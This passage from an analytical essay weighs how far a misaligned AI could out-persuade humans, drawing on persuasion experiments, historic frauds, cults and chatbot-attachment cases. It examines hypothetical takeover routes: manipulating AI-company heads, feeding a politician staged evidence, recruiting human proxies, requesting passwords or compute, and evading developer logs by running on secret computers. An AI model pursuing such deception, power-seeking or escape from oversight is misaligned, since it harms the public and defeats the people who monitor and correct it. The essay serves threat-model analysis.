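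Getting people to listen may be the harder part. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in the journal *Science*, mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people, less than 1%, were willing to discuss politics with an AI. At that rate, an AI that wrote to a million strangers would get about 9,000 conversations. If it won over a tenth of those people, it would gain about 900 supporters. Doubling either the share it won over or the number of people who replied would add another 900.

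This may be why AI does not yet make political persuasion much cheaper. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

### How much room there is above the best humans

People who expect a low ceiling on persuasion think it is less like chess, where the best players beat almost everyone, than like noughts and crosses, where nobody can be much better than a careful child. Unlike chess, persuasion has no fixed rules or clear winner, and success also depends on timing, luck and the listener's mood. Few politicians have risen from nothing more than once, let alone in different countries, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from talent. Salespeople's success may also depend more on finding the right customers and making many attempts than on what they say.

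Hackenburg and colleagues' results partly support this. Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people by 7.2, elite debaters by 8.3, and the same debaters after extra coaching by 9.7. So years of practice and a lot of help only about doubled an ordinary person's effect. Within each group, individuals differed very little.

The AI moved opinions by 13.9 points, while the best individual human moved them by an estimated 9.9. The limit for AI on this task is therefore at least 40% above the best human result. The AI did better by writing long, detailed replies almost instantly, which no human can do. This helps in an argument about policy with someone who is willing to read, but there is less reason to think it would help much in a romance or a religious conversion.

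Another argument for a ceiling is that words have limited power to persuade. The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no superintelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He is very probably right, but human manipulators are not limited to ten words. Most of the Heaven's Gate members who killed themselves, for example, had spent about twenty years in the group.

Persuasion may also be hard for an AI to learn. A developer can check a mathematical proof at once, but learns only months later whether someone has kept believing a lie. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that evolution has long shaped people to persuade each other but not to do mathematics, so there may be less room for improvement in persuasion. The experiments suggest that training on short conversations works, but developers have much less data on frauds that take years.

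People may resist a machine's arguments less than a person's. In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a chatbot that took the other side. Some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine.

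People become harder to persuade when they know someone is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found this effect with a chatbot, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a little education also helped people resist. Honest companies can warn people, but a manipulator would hide its intentions, as Madoff did when he pretended not to want anyone's money.

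The main argument that an AI could surpass human persuaders is that different persuaders succeed with different people, and one AI could copy them all. Suppose ten persuaders each win over 5% of the people they meet, and an AI uses whichever of their methods works best on each person. If all ten win over the same 5%, the AI would do no better than any one of them. If their successes are unrelated, it could win over about 40%. If no two of them win over the same person, it could reach 50%.

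For political arguments, the evidence points towards the low end of this range. Tailoring added little in the study of 42,000 people, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments the same fact-heavy approach beat human persuaders in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners. People may differ more in which guru or lover they would fall for, but these experiments did not test that.

### Winning over a few important people

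An AI might need to persuade only a few people. Hitler's votes made him a serious candidate for chancellor, but he got the job because a handful of men changed Hindenburg's mind. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that the heads of AI companies would be obvious targets, because they already want to think well of what they have built. An AI that controlled such a company through its leader could reach close to a billion users and hide flaws in software that much of the world runs.

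It might do this by being a good adviser. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how an AI could turn a politician against a loyal aide through evidence that builds up over a month. A think tank publishes a critical report on the aide's record, a colleague mentions the aide's absences, and voters send angry emails. All of it comes from the AI or from people who rely on it. Holmes's binder of magazine articles worked in much the same way.

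The politician could refuse to trust any AI, but might then work more slowly than rivals who trust one. A competing AI could also expose the lie, if doing so served its goals and it had access to the evidence. The essay doubts that either defense is reliable, and recommends preventing the copies of an AI used across a government from sharing a large memory, so that they can't easily coordinate.

These arguments are plausible, but they tend to assume that persuading a leader is enough. A chief executive has a board, engineers and lawyers who may object to strange orders. An AI might have to persuade dozens of people, or make each order look ordinary.

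*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also suggests backing many human proxies who seek power on the AI's behalf. If each of 100 proxies has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. But if each also has a 5% chance of reporting the AI, the chance that all 100 keep quiet is only 0.6%. The plan would therefore depend on nobody acting on the reports. This is possible, since the SEC received six complaints about Madoff and still failed to uncover his fraud.

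### People devoted to chatbots

Some people have become deeply attached to AI systems that weren't trying to recruit anyone. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many users found warm and supportive, with the more capable GPT-5. Users protested under the slogan #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes some who wrote about the model as a lost friend, including one "in full grief mode". According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash led OpenAI to temporarily restore GPT-4o for paying users.

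Something similar happened when the company behind Soulmate, an AI companion, shut it down. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) summarises a study in which most users described the shutdown as a death and tried to recreate their companions on other platforms.

Attachment to chatbots has seriously harmed a few people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which chatbots encouraged people's grand ideas about themselves and spoke to them affectionately. False beliefs that the AI was conscious were common in these conversations. One participant died by suicide, and others spent weeks under delusions that damaged their relationships and careers.

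It is hard to know how common strong attachment is. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found emotional attachment in about 20% of the posts it studied by users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. But people who post about a chatbot are probably more attached to it than those who don't. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this would be about 1.2 million people, ten times the worldwide membership that the Unification Church reported in 2014.

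The comparison makes the chatbot look more persuasive than it is, because most of these users have not given up a home or a career for it. The church Barker studied kept about one in 200 of the people who visited a centre, and they worked for it full-time. The number of attached users also depends more on how many people use ChatGPT than on how appealing it is. Still, a group that size would be valuable to an AI trying to get something from its users.

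*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* overstates what such cases show when it treats them as evidence that a superintelligence could easily raise vast numbers of followers. The delusions mostly made people less able to function, and nobody has shown an AI directing a large group of devoted users towards a difficult goal, which even Asahara struggled to do with trained scientists. The #keep4o campaign did temporarily change OpenAI's decision in GPT-4o's favour, without the model having to organise anything. But OpenAI withdrew the model in February 2026, and its admirers could not prevent it.

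### Which limits an AI would escape

| What limited people | Example | Would it limit an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Scam gangs need hundreds of thousands of workers | Much less |
| Reach | Most strangers ignore the message | Yes, unless people already use the AI |
| Secrecy | Theranos's staff talked | Less from accomplices, more from records |
| Repayment | Madoff's customers wanted cash | Only if it promises to pay |
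| Products that must work | Walgreens and JPMorgan used what they bought | Less, if the AI is really capable |
| Exposure | Publicity destroyed Theranos | Yes, and perhaps all at once |

An AI would most clearly escape the limit of labour. A million conversations of 14 minutes each would take one person more than a century of full-time work, but copies of an AI could hold them all at once. This would matter most for persuasion that needs a lot of personal attention. The Unification Church could recruit only as fast as its members could host weekend guests, whereas an AI could give every guest as much attention as they wanted. AI-run scams would benefit for the same reason.

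But copies of an AI can't make people listen. An unknown AI would face the same indifference as any scammer, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect websites and messaging services to check identities more strictly as AI improves. An assistant that hundreds of millions of people already consult doesn't have this problem, but its developer can change or withdraw it.

A long deception is almost impossible to hide when it involves twenty human accomplices. Copies of one AI would be less likely to expose one, because they have no spouses to confide in and no differences of conscience. But an AI's developer may keep a record of everything it writes, whereas Jones could switch off his tape recorder. Developers can also put the same model through thousands of staged situations to see whether it lies, which no investigator could do to Madoff. An AI running secretly on its own computers would avoid these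 checks, but it would have to find and pay for the computers. It would probably also need human helpers with bank accounts, who could reveal the deception.

An AI that ran a Ponzi scheme, promising 10% a year and earning nothing, would run out of cash as surely as a human promoter. But it could ask for things that nobody can demand back, such as a password or permission to run on more computers. Stanford lost hundreds of millions of dollars in his other businesses, but an AI that was very good at investing could earn enough to pay investors what it had promised, in which case its scheme wouldn't be a fraud.

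The same applies to products. Holmes failed because Theranos's machines did not work. An AI could do years of excellent work and lie only once, when it mattered, so every check its customers made before then would come out in its favour. If people obeyed an AI because its advice kept making them rich, its power over them would come partly from the service it provided and not only from persuasion. We can learn little from cases like Theranos about how far that power could go.

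Exposure could hurt an AI more than it hurts a scam gang, whose victims can rarely warn each other. If a widely used AI was found to have deliberately lied to one government, its other users would hear about it, and the developer could shut down every copy. But people might not believe the report, and some would find it hard to stop using the AI. An AI that could make its gains irreversible would also only need to avoid exposure until it had done so.

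### What the record is worth in money

Even the largest frauds took in little compared with what large institutions spend. Madoff's net take was at most about $13 billion, Ezubao took about $8 billion and Stanford at most $5.9 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion in 2025 on data centres and other equipment. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put American military spending in 2024 at $997 billion. Madoff's net take over several decades would have paid for less than five days of that.

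The scam industry takes more, $64 billion a year worldwide by OHCHR's figure. That is about 6% of the American military budget, but many separate gangs share it and have to spend part of it on guards, buildings and bribes.

An AI that only matched Madoff therefore could not come close to paying for an army. But it could afford a lot of computing power, and $13 billion would go further if the AI didn't have to use it to repay investors.

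These sums also leave out the most valuable thing a persuader can win, which is control of an institution that already has money and force. Holmes raised $945 million by selling shares, but Hitler gained control of the German treasury and army by becoming chancellor, and he could never have raised enough from his supporters to buy them.
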